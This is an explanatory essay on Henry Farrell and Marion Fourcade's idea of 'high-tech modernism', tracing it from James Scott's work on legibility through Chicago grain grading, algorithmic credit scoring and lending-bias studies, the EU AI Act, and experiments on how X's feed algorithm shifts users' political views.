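# High-Tech Modernism: Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade on Machine Learning, Classification and Power

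## James Scott's account of the state, and what Farrell and Fourcade took from it

High-tech modernism is the use of machine learning to organize social, economic and political life. Machine learning software finds patterns in data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote out. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade introduced the term in their 2023 essay *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. They argue that machine learning governs people partly as a bureaucracy does, by sorting them into categories. It also distributes opportunities and attention somewhat as a market does, adjusting as people react and making them compete with one another. They argue that this combination makes power hard to see, because people mistake results shaped by a company's software for the plain expression of what everybody wants.

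Farrell teaches international affairs at Johns Hopkins University and has written, with Abraham Newman, on how the United States turned the networks of the world economy into weapons. Fourcade, at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared the economics professions of the United States, Britain and France. The title of her 2017 article with Kieran Healy, "Seeing Like a Market", plays on Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, the starting point for her essay with Farrell.

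Farrell and Fourcade discussed the idea at a roundtable, CASBS's *High-tech Modernism* (2021), which Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences held on November 8, 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They spoke alongside danah boyd, William Janeway, Charlton McIlwain and Zeynep Tufekci, and their essay thanks all four for comments on an earlier version. The essay came out in the Winter 2023 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, with replies by boyd, who studies technology and society, and Janeway, an investor and economist. Farrell and Fourcade mention programs that produce a picture or an essay on request, but most of their examples come from credit scoring, search engines, streaming and social media. They report no experiment or data of their own. They call the essay a "short piece" and say they hope to write more.

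### Scott's argument

The essay draws on *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by James Scott, a Yale political scientist whose work was equally close to anthropology and history. Scott set out to explain why states have so often been at odds with nomads, runaway slaves and other people who move around. He came to think that officials wanted to settle such people to tax them, conscript them and keep them from rebelling, and that this was one case of a much wider problem.

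An official in a capital city does not know, as villagers do, who farms which field or whose son is whose. So officials create standard categories, such as surnames, registered plots of land and occupations, assign each person or thing to one, and add up the totals. Scott calls the result legibility, meaning that the society has been simplified into categories and records that an administrator can read and act on.

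Officials lose sight of whatever the categories leave out. A person's working life may change from day to day, but the statistics record only whether he has a job. Scott does not count this as a fault in itself, since a map that showed every pothole would be useless. His stronger claim is that officials, backed by courts, police and tax offices, can make people live by the categories. A land register drawn up for tax purposes starts as a rough description of who holds what, but once the courts accept no other evidence, it determines who owns the land.

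Surnames are one of Scott's examples. Most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century. A given name was enough for the neighbors, but a tax collector needed a second name to tell apart all the Johns and Williams in a district, and if a man offered none, the clerk invented one. In the Philippines, the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, imposed surnames by decree in 1849. Local officials assigned them from an alphabetical catalog, with a few pages for each town, so in some places everyone's surname began with the same letter. Teachers had to forbid their pupils to use any other name, and officials had to refuse any document without the new one. Clavería expected the resulting tax list to bring in at least five times its cost every year. But the clerks rarely recorded the old names beside the new ones, so the government found it very hard to trace property and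 tax payments from before the change.

The rebuilding of Paris is another of Scott's examples. Between 1853 and 1869 Baron Haussmann, the prefect who ran the city for Louis Napoleon, cut straight boulevards through it. Parisians had put up barricades nine times in the 25 years before 1851, mostly in packed working-class districts where outsiders could not find their way, and the new roads let troops reach those districts quickly from their barracks. Scott acknowledges that the project also brought aqueducts and better sewers to a city where cholera had killed 18,400 people in the early 1830s. But it uprooted tens of thousands of residents. Many of them ended up in Belleville, on the edge of the city, which became just the sort of impenetrable, rebellious quarter that Haussmann had been demolishing.

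States have long sought legibility, and Scott thinks any modern state needs it, for vaccination as much as for conscription. He uses "high modernism" to mean the further belief that experts can redesign society by rational planning, and the practice that followed from it. He traces it to the confidence in science and industry that grew in Europe and North America after about 1830, and finds it on both the left and the right, in Lenin and in the Shah of Iran.

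Scott explains why the grand plans failed using two Greek words, techne and metis. Techne is knowledge that people can write down as exact rules. Metis is practical knowledge gained by long experience, such as a farmer's feel for his own soil and weather. Every working system depends on both. When workers in a dispute follow the rulebook to the letter, production nearly stops, because the factory relies on habits and improvisations that the rulebook leaves out. A planner who has only techne will design a farm or a village that lacks whatever made the old one work. Scott's gravest examples of such failures are Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian peasants into planned villages.

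Farrell and Fourcade adopt Scott's account of legibility almost whole. They write that legibility is primarily about classification, and that machine learning makes classification possible on a far larger scale. They use "high modernism" more loosely than Scott does, applying it to the whole world of bureaucratic record-keeping and counting surnames and Haussmann's boulevards among its works. In Scott's book, surnames go back to China in roughly the fourth century BC, long before anyone thought of planning a society scientifically, and Haussmann's Paris only foreshadows the high-modernist schemes. Scott's evidence that categories discard information and then reshape what they describe applies directly to software that classifies people, but his evidence about mass death concerns utopian plans backed by an army and has little bearing on credit scores.

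### Grain grading in Chicago

Scott wrote mainly about governments, but he thought big business flattened differences just as thoroughly, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay." Farrell and Fourcade cite the example of the historian William Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), which describes how Chicago's merchants turned wheat into an abstraction.

Before the railroads, wheat went to market in sacks. The farmer or storekeeper who shipped it owned it until the final sale, it was kept separate from other people's wheat, and the buyer looked at a sample before naming a price. The steam-powered grain elevator, a tall warehouse in which a conveyor lifted loose grain into bins, made wheat much cheaper to move. By the late 1850s, moving a bushel from rail car to ship cost half a cent in Chicago, less than a tenth of the cost in St. Louis, where dockworkers still carried sacks.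 But half-empty bins wasted money, so the elevator operators wanted to mix different farmers' wheat, which they couldn't do as long as each farmer owned his particular grain.

The Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, solved the problem in 1856 by dividing wheat into three categories (white winter, red winter and spring) and setting a standard for each. A farmer who delivered spring wheat now got a receipt for the same quantity of spring wheat from any farm, and he could sell the receipt. By 1860 there were ten grades for wheat alone, and the Board had its own inspectors. A New York dealer could order five thousand bushels of Chicago No. 2 spring by telegraph without seeing it. Traders could also sell wheat that was still in the ground, which is how the modern futures market began.

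Farmers gained from this too, with a market that stayed open all winter and, in time, a reason to clean their grain. In 1852, before the grades existed, four farmers brought wheat to Chicago that ranged from clean and prime to sprouted or deliberately dirtied, and all four got between 47 and 50 cents a bushel.

The grades had edges, though, and wheat does not. In 1860 spring wheat of more than 59 pounds a bushel counted as No. 1, wheat of 56 to 59 pounds as No. 2, and anything lighter as Rejected. An ounce either way at the 56-pound line could change the price by ten cents a bushel, or $50 on a family's crop of 500 bushels. Cronon works out what an elevator operator could make of this:

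- He takes in 1,000 bushels of No. 2 wheat weighing 59 pounds a bushel, and 1,000 bushels of Rejected wheat weighing 55.
- He mixes them. The result is 2,000 bushels averaging (59 + 55) / 2 = 57 pounds, and all of it now qualifies as No. 2.
- If No. 2 sells for ten cents more than Rejected, the 1,000 bushels he bought as Rejected have gained 1,000 × $0.10 = $100.

Both farmers had received the correct grade, but they still believed the operator had stolen the $100 from them, and they had trouble saying exactly what the theft consisted of.

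In their one sentence on the episode, Farrell and Fourcade say that the power to categorize lets grain buyers create categories that favor them over farmers. Cronon's account is more complicated. He does say that a system with few grades helps buyers, who can pocket the differences within each grade. But the Board that wrote the grades had as many sellers as buyers among its members, and most members traded on both sides, so it had no standing reason to favor either. The operators who profited from mixing had not designed the system, but they controlled the bins. Five partnerships ran all the large elevators in the city, and each elevator had an exclusive contract with a railroad, so a farmer could not take his wheat elsewhere. Only the operators knew how much grain the city held, and they used that knowledge to speculate.

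Farmers and Board members distrusted each other but became allies against the elevator operators. A committee of the Board drafted the article of the 1870 Illinois constitution that forbade operators to mix grades of grain without permission. The state took over grain inspection the next year, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the US Supreme Court upheld the state's right to regulate the elevators.

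This history supports the essay's general point that markets need classification as much as tax offices do, and that a line drawn across something that varies continuously will create winners and losers. In Chicago, who won depended less on who had drawn the line than on who controlled the grain and the information on either side of it. The losers also had the advantage of knowing where the line was, and a farmer could check his own wheat against it by weighing it.

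### Farrell's criticism of Scott

Scott died in July 2024. A few days later, Farrell wrote an admiring post about him, *High Modernism made our world* (2024), in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. Farrell most values Scott's diagnosis of what goes wrong when people treat a complex society as a set of engineering problems. He finds that it also applies to technologies that were barely established when Scott was writing. In his view, the planners of the 1960s relied on techne when they designed cities for "abstract citizens", and Silicon Valley's executives later did the same when they trusted algorithms to make the world more efficient and harmonious.

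Farrell complains that Scott's book offers no "general compelling alternative." Scott loved the knowledge of peasants and craftsmen and the societies that ran on it, but almost nobody, including most peasants, wants to go back to those societies. Scott accepted, a little grudgingly, that a tolerable modern life depends on the machinery of states and markets. He also looked to democracy to check bureaucrats and give them information they would otherwise miss. Farrell thinks Scott never combined these ideas into an alternative nearly as forceful as his criticism. Farrell mentions some candidates, including the economist Suresh Naidu's suggestion that we build a better high modernism. He leaves open whether language models can capture some of the tacit knowledge that written rules miss.

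A reader disagreed in the first comment under the post, writing that Scott does offer a rule. The reader argued that high modernism may well be worthwhile for many problems, and that the danger comes when it is combined with authoritarian violence. Planners, the reader wrote, should use it in moderation and revise their picture of the world when people with practical knowledge object.

Scott's book supports much of this. He says that a full-scale disaster requires four things together: a society made legible, a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. He denies making a "blanket case" against planning, and adds that high modernism could lead to reform where planners had to bargain with organized citizens. But his second argument, that plans fail because they leave out what people on the ground know, does not depend on force.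 Coercion makes the failure deadly and keeps anyone from correcting it. Removing coercion gives people a chance to object, but planners can still ignore them.

So the reader is right about Scott's target, at least for the catastrophes, and Farrell's complaint mostly stands. Scott does ask for institutions that leave room for metis, and he proposes judging a plan by whether it adds to the skill, knowledge and responsibility of the people in it. That is a sensible test for a plan someone has already proposed, but it gives little help to a health ministry, or a company with a billion users, that has to decide how to organize itself.

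### Machine learning and moral economy

Chicago's inspectors followed a written rule that anything under 56 pounds was graded Rejected. In supervised learning, instead of writing a rule, developers give a program many examples already labeled with the right answer, such as old loans marked "repaid" or "not repaid". The program adjusts itself until its answers match those labels as closely as possible, then applies what it has learned to new applicants.

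Unsupervised learning starts without labels. For example, a program might take the viewing histories of a streaming service's customers and group people whose histories look alike. The groups may have no name and may not match any category that anyone had in mind. In both supervised and unsupervised learning, people still choose which data to collect and what should count as a right answer or a close resemblance. Farrell and Fourcade treat both methods as successors to the clerk and his filing cabinet, because both make it easier to sort large amounts of unorganized material.

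The "moral economy" in the essay's title is the set of shared ideas about fairness, merit and authority that an economic order relies on and fosters. The farmers whose wheat the elevators mixed felt cheated even though they could point to no false weight or wrong grade, presumably because they thought whoever grew good wheat should get its value. Farrell and Fourcade argue that bureaucracy and machine learning encourage different ideas of this kind. A bureaucracy treats everyone in a category alike, which reinforces a sense that people are the same. Software that scores and ranks individuals encourages them to see one another as competitors, each of whom deserves whatever the score brings.

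## How machine learning sorts people, and how they can answer back

A tax office and a streaming service both put people into categories, but in very different ways. The table compares the official category "married" with the groups into which Netflix sorts its viewers, one of Farrell and Fourcade's examples of machine-learned categories.

| | "Married" | A Netflix viewer group |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Legislators and officials write a definition | Software finds a pattern in viewing data, by a method the company chose |
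| How many there are | A handful, few enough to print on a form | More than two thousand |
| Whether a person can name it | Yes | Usually not, and it may have no name |
| How it changes | Someone rewrites the law or the form | It can shift as viewers watch new things |

Watching a film may move a viewer from one Netflix group to another, much as a newlywed ticks a different box on a form. Farrell and Fourcade add that unusual tastes could in principle lead the software to create a new group. In a government office, somebody would have to decide to add a new box to the form. They argue that because the groups can be so narrow, machine learning discards much less information about people than the old bureaucracies did.

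The contrast is not always this sharp. Anyone can understand the labels in their other examples, such as subprime borrowers and fans of action movies with strong female characters. But a person usually can't find out whether a company has applied such a label to her, or what it did as a result.

### The feedback argument

Farrell and Fourcade care about this difference because it affects how people can respond. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

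1. People who know how an institution has classified them often react. They may grow into the description, or they may contest the category, its boundaries or their own place in it.
2. The officials and experts behind the category sometimes revise it in response.
3. People mostly do not know which machine-learned categories they are in, and could not always make sense of them if they did.
4. The software still records how people behave and adjusts the categories accordingly.
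5. So automatic adjustment replaces a process in which people knowingly took part.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote that classifications, once people know about them, "change the ways in which individuals experience themselves." Farrell and Fourcade call the automatic kind of adjustment "cybernetic," in the mathematician Norbert Wiener's original sense of self-correcting. A thermostat is a simple example. People affect it when they open a window, even if they don't know it is there, and it always corrects toward the temperature somebody set.

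How much people have lost depends on how well the old process for objecting worked, and Farrell and Fourcade admit that even democratic governments often ignored inconvenient complaints, especially from marginalized groups. The third premise is also a matter of degree, since people who cannot see a category may still guess at it and change what they do. Farrell and Fourcade themselves claim that objecting now typically takes a specialist in computing, and that the systems often mystify even their designers.

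### From redlining to phone batteries

Their main case is consumer credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by race or sex, or by stand-ins such as marital status. They also practiced redlining, which meant refusing to lend in whole neighborhoods, most of them poor and Black. After the law banned this, lenders turned to statistical scores of each person's risk. Later, some applied machine learning to much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

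Farrell and Fourcade credit the battery example to Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018), a book about China and Silicon Valley, so the example is weak evidence about American banks. Janeway notes in his reply that their essay seems to be about the capitalist West and that a Chinese or Russian version of high-tech modernism would probably need a different analysis.

An invented example shows what changed for borrowers. Ruth and Dolores are neighbors on a redlined street. Under the map, the bank refuses them both for the same reason, and everyone on the street has the same grievance. Then the bank replaces the map with a score that estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. Ruth gets 0.95 and Dolores 0.80, and the bank lends to anyone at 0.90 or above. (That cutoff makes sense if the bank earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $900 on a default, because at 0.90 it breaks even: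 0.90 × $100 = 0.10 × $900.)

Ruth now gets the loan that the bank once denied her because of the map, which is a gain. The bank still refuses Dolores, who no longer has a neighbor with the same complaint or a map to point to. Farrell and Fourcade conclude that scoring made it harder to contest a refusal or to act together against it, and that machine learning made it even harder.

### What the lender never learns

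If the bank has misjudged Dolores, a self-correcting system ought to find out. Suppose 100 applicants have Ruth's score and 100 have Dolores's, and consider two mistakes the model could make:

- **The score is too generous to people like Ruth.** Only 80 of them repay, where the model predicted 95. The bank sees 20 defaults instead of 5 and loses 20 × $900 − 80 × $100 = $10,000, so it has every reason to fix the model.
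- **The score is too harsh on people like Dolores.** In truth 95 of them would repay, and lending to them would earn 95 × $100 − 5 × $900 = $5,000. But the bank has refused them all, so it has no repayments to learn from and the model stays as it is.

A lender that learns only from the loans it grants will therefore correct its mistakes about people it accepted, but not about people it wrongly refused. It can find some of those mistakes by lending to a few people below the cutoff as an experiment, or by checking whether people it refused repaid other lenders. Outside researchers have the same problem. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had repayment records for loans made through a large American online platform, but not for applicants who were refused. They acknowledge that their test would miss a lender that turned away minority applicants at random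 and treated the rest fairly.

Netflix is better placed than a lender to correct its mistakes, because a bad recommendation does little harm and Netflix can try another the next day. The word "cybernetic" therefore fits streaming better than lending.

Janeway doubts the learning itself, arguing that as data sets grow, the number of correlations in them grows exponentially and the causal ones become harder to find among the false ones. Even counting only pairs, 10 variables have 45 possible correlations and 1,000 have 499,500. If none of the 1,000 variables were related, a test that wrongly flags one pair in twenty would still find about 25,000 correlations.

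This problem comes from collecting more facts about each person. Collecting the same facts about more people makes chance patterns easier to weed out, and developers also check their models on data they held back. Coots and colleagues ran this check when they rebuilt the platform's risk model from its own variables. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, their model rated the defaulter as riskier about two-thirds of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the patterns were real but fairly weak.

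Janeway also argues that data get their meaning from the context in which people produced and used them. A low phone battery might mean carelessness, an old phone, or a long shift away from a charger, but the software receives only the percentage. This weakens Farrell and Fourcade's suggestion that machine learning strips away less than bureaucracy did, because a lender can have far more details about Dolores than the redlining map contained and still misunderstand her.

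Weak signals do strengthen another part of their argument. If applicants learned that a full battery helped, they would charge their phones before applying, and the signal would soon be useless. A lender that relies on such signals therefore has a good reason to keep them secret, which stops people from reacting in the way Hacking described.

### Studies of algorithmic lending

Farrell and Fourcade, citing other scholars, say that scores based on behavior avoid blatant racial discrimination but leave racial disparities in place, make them harder to see, and sometimes let them spread.

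The evidence that disparities persist is strong. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined nearly nine million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. Every application had gone through one of three automated systems, which estimate risk and are not allowed to use race or stand-ins for it such as ZIP code. If lenders had followed the software's recommendations, the gap would still have been about nine percentage points.

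Most of that gap came from applicants' finances. Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average, and their debts were larger relative to their incomes. When the researchers compared applicants with similar finances and the same recommendation from the software, the gap was two percentage points, compared with about eight in a study from the early 1990s. At least some of the remaining gap seems to reflect risks that the researchers could not observe. Lenders were more likely to override the software against minority applicants and in favor of white ones. Bhutta and colleagues, who published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, caution that the differences in finances may themselves come partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market.

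More recent figures show a similar gap. According to *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), lenders in New York State refused 17.0% of 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of 82,721 white applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages in 2022.

This was fairly easy to see because US mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race. For other loans, the law forbids lenders to collect it. The audit by Coots and colleagues covers 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 on a platform where software made every decision. The platform had to estimate borrowers' race and sex, largely from their names. The researchers reasoned that a lender who prices risk accurately should earn about the same return on every group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to women returned 9.1%, and loans to men returned 8.3%.

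Women were paying too much for the risk they posed, and Black borrowers relatively little. The rebuilt model, which left out race and sex as the law requires, overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and sex corrected both errors but would have cut approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points.

This is good evidence that the new kind of discrimination is "harder to see". No woman could have discovered the overcharge from her own loan, and the researchers needed the platform's confidential data to find it. But the racial error ran in the opposite direction from what Farrell and Fourcade's account would lead most readers to expect. The rule against using race and sex, which Congress wrote to stop older, visible discrimination, also made the new kind harder to correct.

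Whether ordinary credit scores are biased against Black Americans depends on how bias is defined. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Hendren, Bakker and colleagues (2025) linked credit, census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans and found that Black borrowers fall behind on payments more often than white borrowers with the same score, which suggests that the score understates their risk. Yet among 25-year-olds with spotless repayment records before and after that age, Black consumers scored over 30 points lower than white ones, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time*.

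Both results can be true, because a score reflects how people with similar files have behaved. A reliable payer whose file resembles those of defaulters will get the same low score. So even an "individual" score puts a person in a group, though the group has no name and its members have no way to find each other.

It is less clear whether machine learning makes the gaps worse than older methods did. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) found that their machine-learning model was more accurate than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and that it raised these borrowers' standing. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes mortgage research in which machine learning instead widened differences between and within racial groups, mainly because a more flexible model finds patterns that a simpler one misses. It also describes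 evidence that algorithmic lenders have reduced discrimination without ending it. I don't think these studies support a general claim that the disparities spread.

### Discrimination law and the EU's AI Act

American lenders must avoid both disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, which means using a procedure that produces unequal results without a business need for it. Leaving race out of the data does not settle the matter. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that a ZIP code, an occupation or a surname can carry the same information. (Surnames, which once made people legible to the tax collector, now make their race legible to lenders and to the auditors who check on them.)

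*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on interviews with people who work on lenders' compliance with these rules. Many said that when a model failed their firm's test for disparate impact, they looked for another that performed about as well with less disparity. Some complained that regulators gave no concrete guidance on how to run the test. Farrell and Fourcade tend to understate this kind of deliberate human feedback, though here it comes from specialists and not from the borrowers.

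boyd (2023), in *The Structuring Work of Algorithms*, her reply to Farrell and Fourcade, argues that such law has a deeper gap. It starts from a "class" of people. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 named race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and the state then had to collect data in those categories so that people could prove discrimination. Machine learning needs no such categories. It can group people by whatever features are available, or work from their position in a network of connections, and the people it disadvantages may not belong to any class that the law protects.

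Her best example is the software that assigns shifts to workers. A company could design it around what workers want, but its customers are employers. According to boyd, the schedules often give few workers enough hours to qualify for benefits, and commonly keep colleagues from working together often enough to form a union. This hurts all of them, whatever their race or sex, and the employer has broken no discrimination law.

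boyd gives no measure of how common this is, and the lending studies cannot supply one, since they look only for gaps between the familiar classes. If she is right, Farrell and Fourcade have understated the problem. People would struggle to contest these systems even if they could see them, because the law has no name for what happened to them. She also disagrees with them about where the power lies. She regards categories as "frozen slices" of a shifting network, and high-tech modernism as an extension of high modernism rather than a break with it.

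She also argues that an algorithm moves the political fight to the data. Congress used to quarrel after every census over how many representatives each state should get. In 1929 it fixed the total and the formula in advance, and the quarrel shifted to the census. This qualifies the claim that automatic adjustment replaces knowing contestation, since people who know what data a system uses can still fight over it. But the apportionment formula was public, whereas Dolores does not know what data the bank's model uses, so mainly insiders can influence the model this way. Mortgage lenders could tilt the data by understating minority applicants' incomes, but Bhutta and colleagues checked for this against a survey of borrowers and found no clear evidence.

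The European Union's AI Act partly avoids boyd's objection because it regulates uses of AI, whichever group they harm. Farrell and Fourcade knew it only as a 2021 proposal to require frequent human review of "high risk" algorithms. It became law in 2024, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2, 2027. Private lenders' systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives lenders some reason not to redesign them.

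Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the delay from the opposite side to Farrell and Fourcade. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has given itself more time without fixing that.

The definition of credit scoring also matters. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and the rules cover an agency's score that another company uses to decide on a loan. They exclude software that groups customers by behavior, if it plays no part in judging their creditworthiness, and separate tools that only set the price of a loan, even if they use credit-score data. If the guidelines stay as drafted, a lender could use such a pricing tool to overcharge women, much as the American platform did, without the tool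 counting as high-risk.

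## Competition, hidden hierarchy and the authority of experts

A credit score ranks borrowers as well as grouping them. Farrell and Fourcade think that such ranking spreads a market's idea of fairness to things that people used to judge in other ways. Software now ranks people, organizations and ideas, each by a particular measure of merit, and whoever ranks highest appears to have won a fair contest. It is "as though anyone who applies themselves can do well," they write, no matter where they started. They add that the companies running these contests would rather not compete themselves, and cite an article by the investor Peter Thiel called "Competition Is for Losers."

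### How a score comes to look earned

Fourcade had already worked out much of this argument with the sociologist Kieran Healy in *Seeing like a market* (2017). They start from the fact that companies record what people do. Most people assume that behavior is a matter of choice, so a number calculated from the record looks like a measure of character, and a price or refusal based on it looks deserved.

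Credit records don't show how luck affects who pays on time. Suppose two people run out of money in the same month, and one has a parent who pays the bill. The records will show one reliable payer and one late one. Employers and landlords also consult credit reports, so the late payer may miss out on a job or an apartment and then find the next bill even harder to pay.

People who score well may not notice that they are being judged. When Fourcade tried to buy gas in a poor part of Oakland, her card company declined the payment, and the clerk blamed the neighborhood. The card worked a few minutes later, back in Berkeley. A customer whose card always works never has to think about the software's prediction of where someone like her shops. Fourcade and Healy say that such a customer experiences this as "a well-deserved kind of ease."

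People with low scores can still be valuable to businesses. Companies may pay a lot for a list of people with gambling problems. So a ranking that looks like a judgment of merit can also help a company find the customers it can most easily exploit.

Fourcade and Healy later extended the argument from markets to all of society in their book *The Ordinal Society*. *Every Relevant Detail*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, illustrates it with dating apps, where people find their "correct" rank by winning and losing matches. In their *Aeon* essay *Authenticate Thyself* (2025), Fourcade and Healy explain that such systems appeal to people because ranking seems to free individuals from the groups they were born into and promises "just rewards for the entrepreneurial." That promise is partly true, as with Ruth's loan.

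All this is theory. "Or so we claim," Fourcade and Healy write at the end of the 2017 article, and they admit that they don't know whether these tendencies will fully develop. They offer no survey showing that people with low scores think they deserve them. Farrell and Fourcade themselves mention the "robust offense and disbelief" that many people feel about algorithmic judgments, and someone offended by her score has hardly accepted it as deserved. A more cautious claim is that a ranking makes it easier for the company to defend a result as earned, whether or not the people at the bottom agree.

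### Who decides what counts as winning

The company that runs a platform decides what counts as winning there by choosing the objective function, the quantity that its algorithm is set to maximize. Farrell and Fourcade contrast social media companies, which want people to keep scrolling so that they see more advertisements, with Amazon, which cares more about getting people to buy things.

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. A site can show a runner one of two videos. She would watch six minutes of a quarrel about whether running ruins the knees and have a 1-in-1,000 chance of buying shoes afterward. She would watch three minutes of a shoe review and have a 1-in-50 chance of buying a pair. If the site earns $30 a pair, its expected profit is $0.03 from the quarrel and $0.60 from the review.

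- A feed that maximizes viewing time shows her the quarrel.
- A shop that maximizes profit from sales shows her the review.
- A company that wants both has to decide how many minutes of viewing a dollar is worth. If it settles on *w* minutes, the quarrel scores 6 + 0.03*w* and the review scores 3 + 0.60*w*. The review wins once *w* is more than 3 / 0.57, or about 5.3.

The runner sees a video and knows nothing about *w*. If she watches, the company records that she liked what it showed her, but it can't tell from this what she would have picked from a different list. The result of the company's decision then looks like her own wish, which is what Farrell and Fourcade mean when they say that hierarchy has become less visible without going away.

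Sellers face the same problem. Farrell and Fourcade cite the legal scholar Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argued that Amazon uses its sales data and its control over search results to strengthen its hold on the market. Chicago's elevator operators had a similar advantage when they controlled both the grain and the information about it.

The hierarchy is not always well hidden. Janeway thinks the pursuit of profit has visibly corrupted the results of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Users who notice such a decline can tell that the company's interests differ from theirs, even if they can't see how the ranking works.

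### Coders, professionals and the crowd

According to Farrell and Fourcade, the new elite of coders claims to speak for the public, whereas Scott's planners claimed to know better than the public did. The coders use likes, clicks and comments as evidence of what the crowd thinks. An older elite bases its authority on professional, scientific or bureaucratic knowledge. Judges, journalists and police officers have resisted algorithms in their own work, sometimes because they find them useless and sometimes because they see a threat to their status. Farrell and Fourcade think both sides have a stake in the dispute.

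Farrell and Fourcade run together two different challenges to experts. The makers of a program that reads X-rays claim that it is more accurate than a radiologist, and anyone with the patients' later diagnoses can check this. The makers of a social media feed claim that it gives people what they want, which is much harder to check, because the main evidence is how people used the feed. A doctor can reasonably object that popularity is no guide to medical truth, but that objection doesn't apply to a program that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

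Farrell and Fourcade also distinguish their view from that of Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) stresses manipulation. In *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity* (2024), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi summarize her view that companies use feedback from their users to modify behavior automatically, writing the "music" to which people "dance."

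Farrell and Fourcade reply that such manipulation may or may not work. They worry more that people have come to believe they can pick whatever they like from the knowledge online, that anyone can be an expert, and that the algorithm will sort things out. They also worry that people think their freedom depends on keeping things this way. This harm would remain even if every targeted advertisement failed. But Farrell and Fourcade give no evidence of how many people think like this, so their claim is harder to test than Zuboff's.

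### Do feeds create closed worlds of belief?

Farrell and Fourcade also claim that ranking, by showing people more of what they and others like them have already watched, can in time produce "incompatible and self-sustaining islands" of shared belief. Outsiders have had trouble testing such claims because, as *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (NYU CSMaP, 2025) explains, a realistic experiment usually needs the platform's cooperation, and platforms rarely cooperate. Two teams found ways to run experiments on X without the company's help.

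X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 Americans to one of the two feeds in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed.

Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people moved to the algorithm also cared more about issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime, and had a lower opinion of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning the algorithm off changed none of these views.

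According to the researchers, the difference probably arose because some users began to follow conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them after it was turned off. The algorithm had promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organizations.

This is some of the best evidence for Farrell and Fourcade's hidden hierarchy. A user who turns the algorithm off sees posts from accounts she chose to follow, but the algorithm may have led her to some of those accounts. The findings are weaker evidence for islands of belief, because opinions shifted in one direction on average, and turning the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on party allegiance or affective polarization (hostility toward the opposing party).

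The other team, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), changed the mix of posts within X's algorithmic feed. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, they wrote a browser extension that sent each participant's feed to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text. They used the model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and counted any post with at least four as hostile.

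The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three ordinary days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down one group's feed and added more of them to another's, while control groups saw their usual feeds. Participants rated their warmth toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with the controls, warmth rose by 2.11 points in the group that saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.48 in the group that saw more.

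These effects are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. But Piccardi and colleagues point out that each is about as large as three years' change in American partisan feeling. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers found no significant change in likes or reposts. So whoever controls a feed can probably change how its users feel about their opponents without most of them noticing.

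In the same data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that optimized only for engagement would therefore favor political posts, but not necessarily hostile ones over moderate ones.

Earlier studies also provide little evidence that feeds divide people into separate islands. Gauthier and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, in which a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization, and research on Google and YouTube that found little sign of "filter bubbles." Closed worlds might take years to form, so experiments lasting weeks can't rule them out. But so far there is much stronger evidence that feeds shift opinions and feelings than that they isolate people from one another.

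### Farrell's later view of social media

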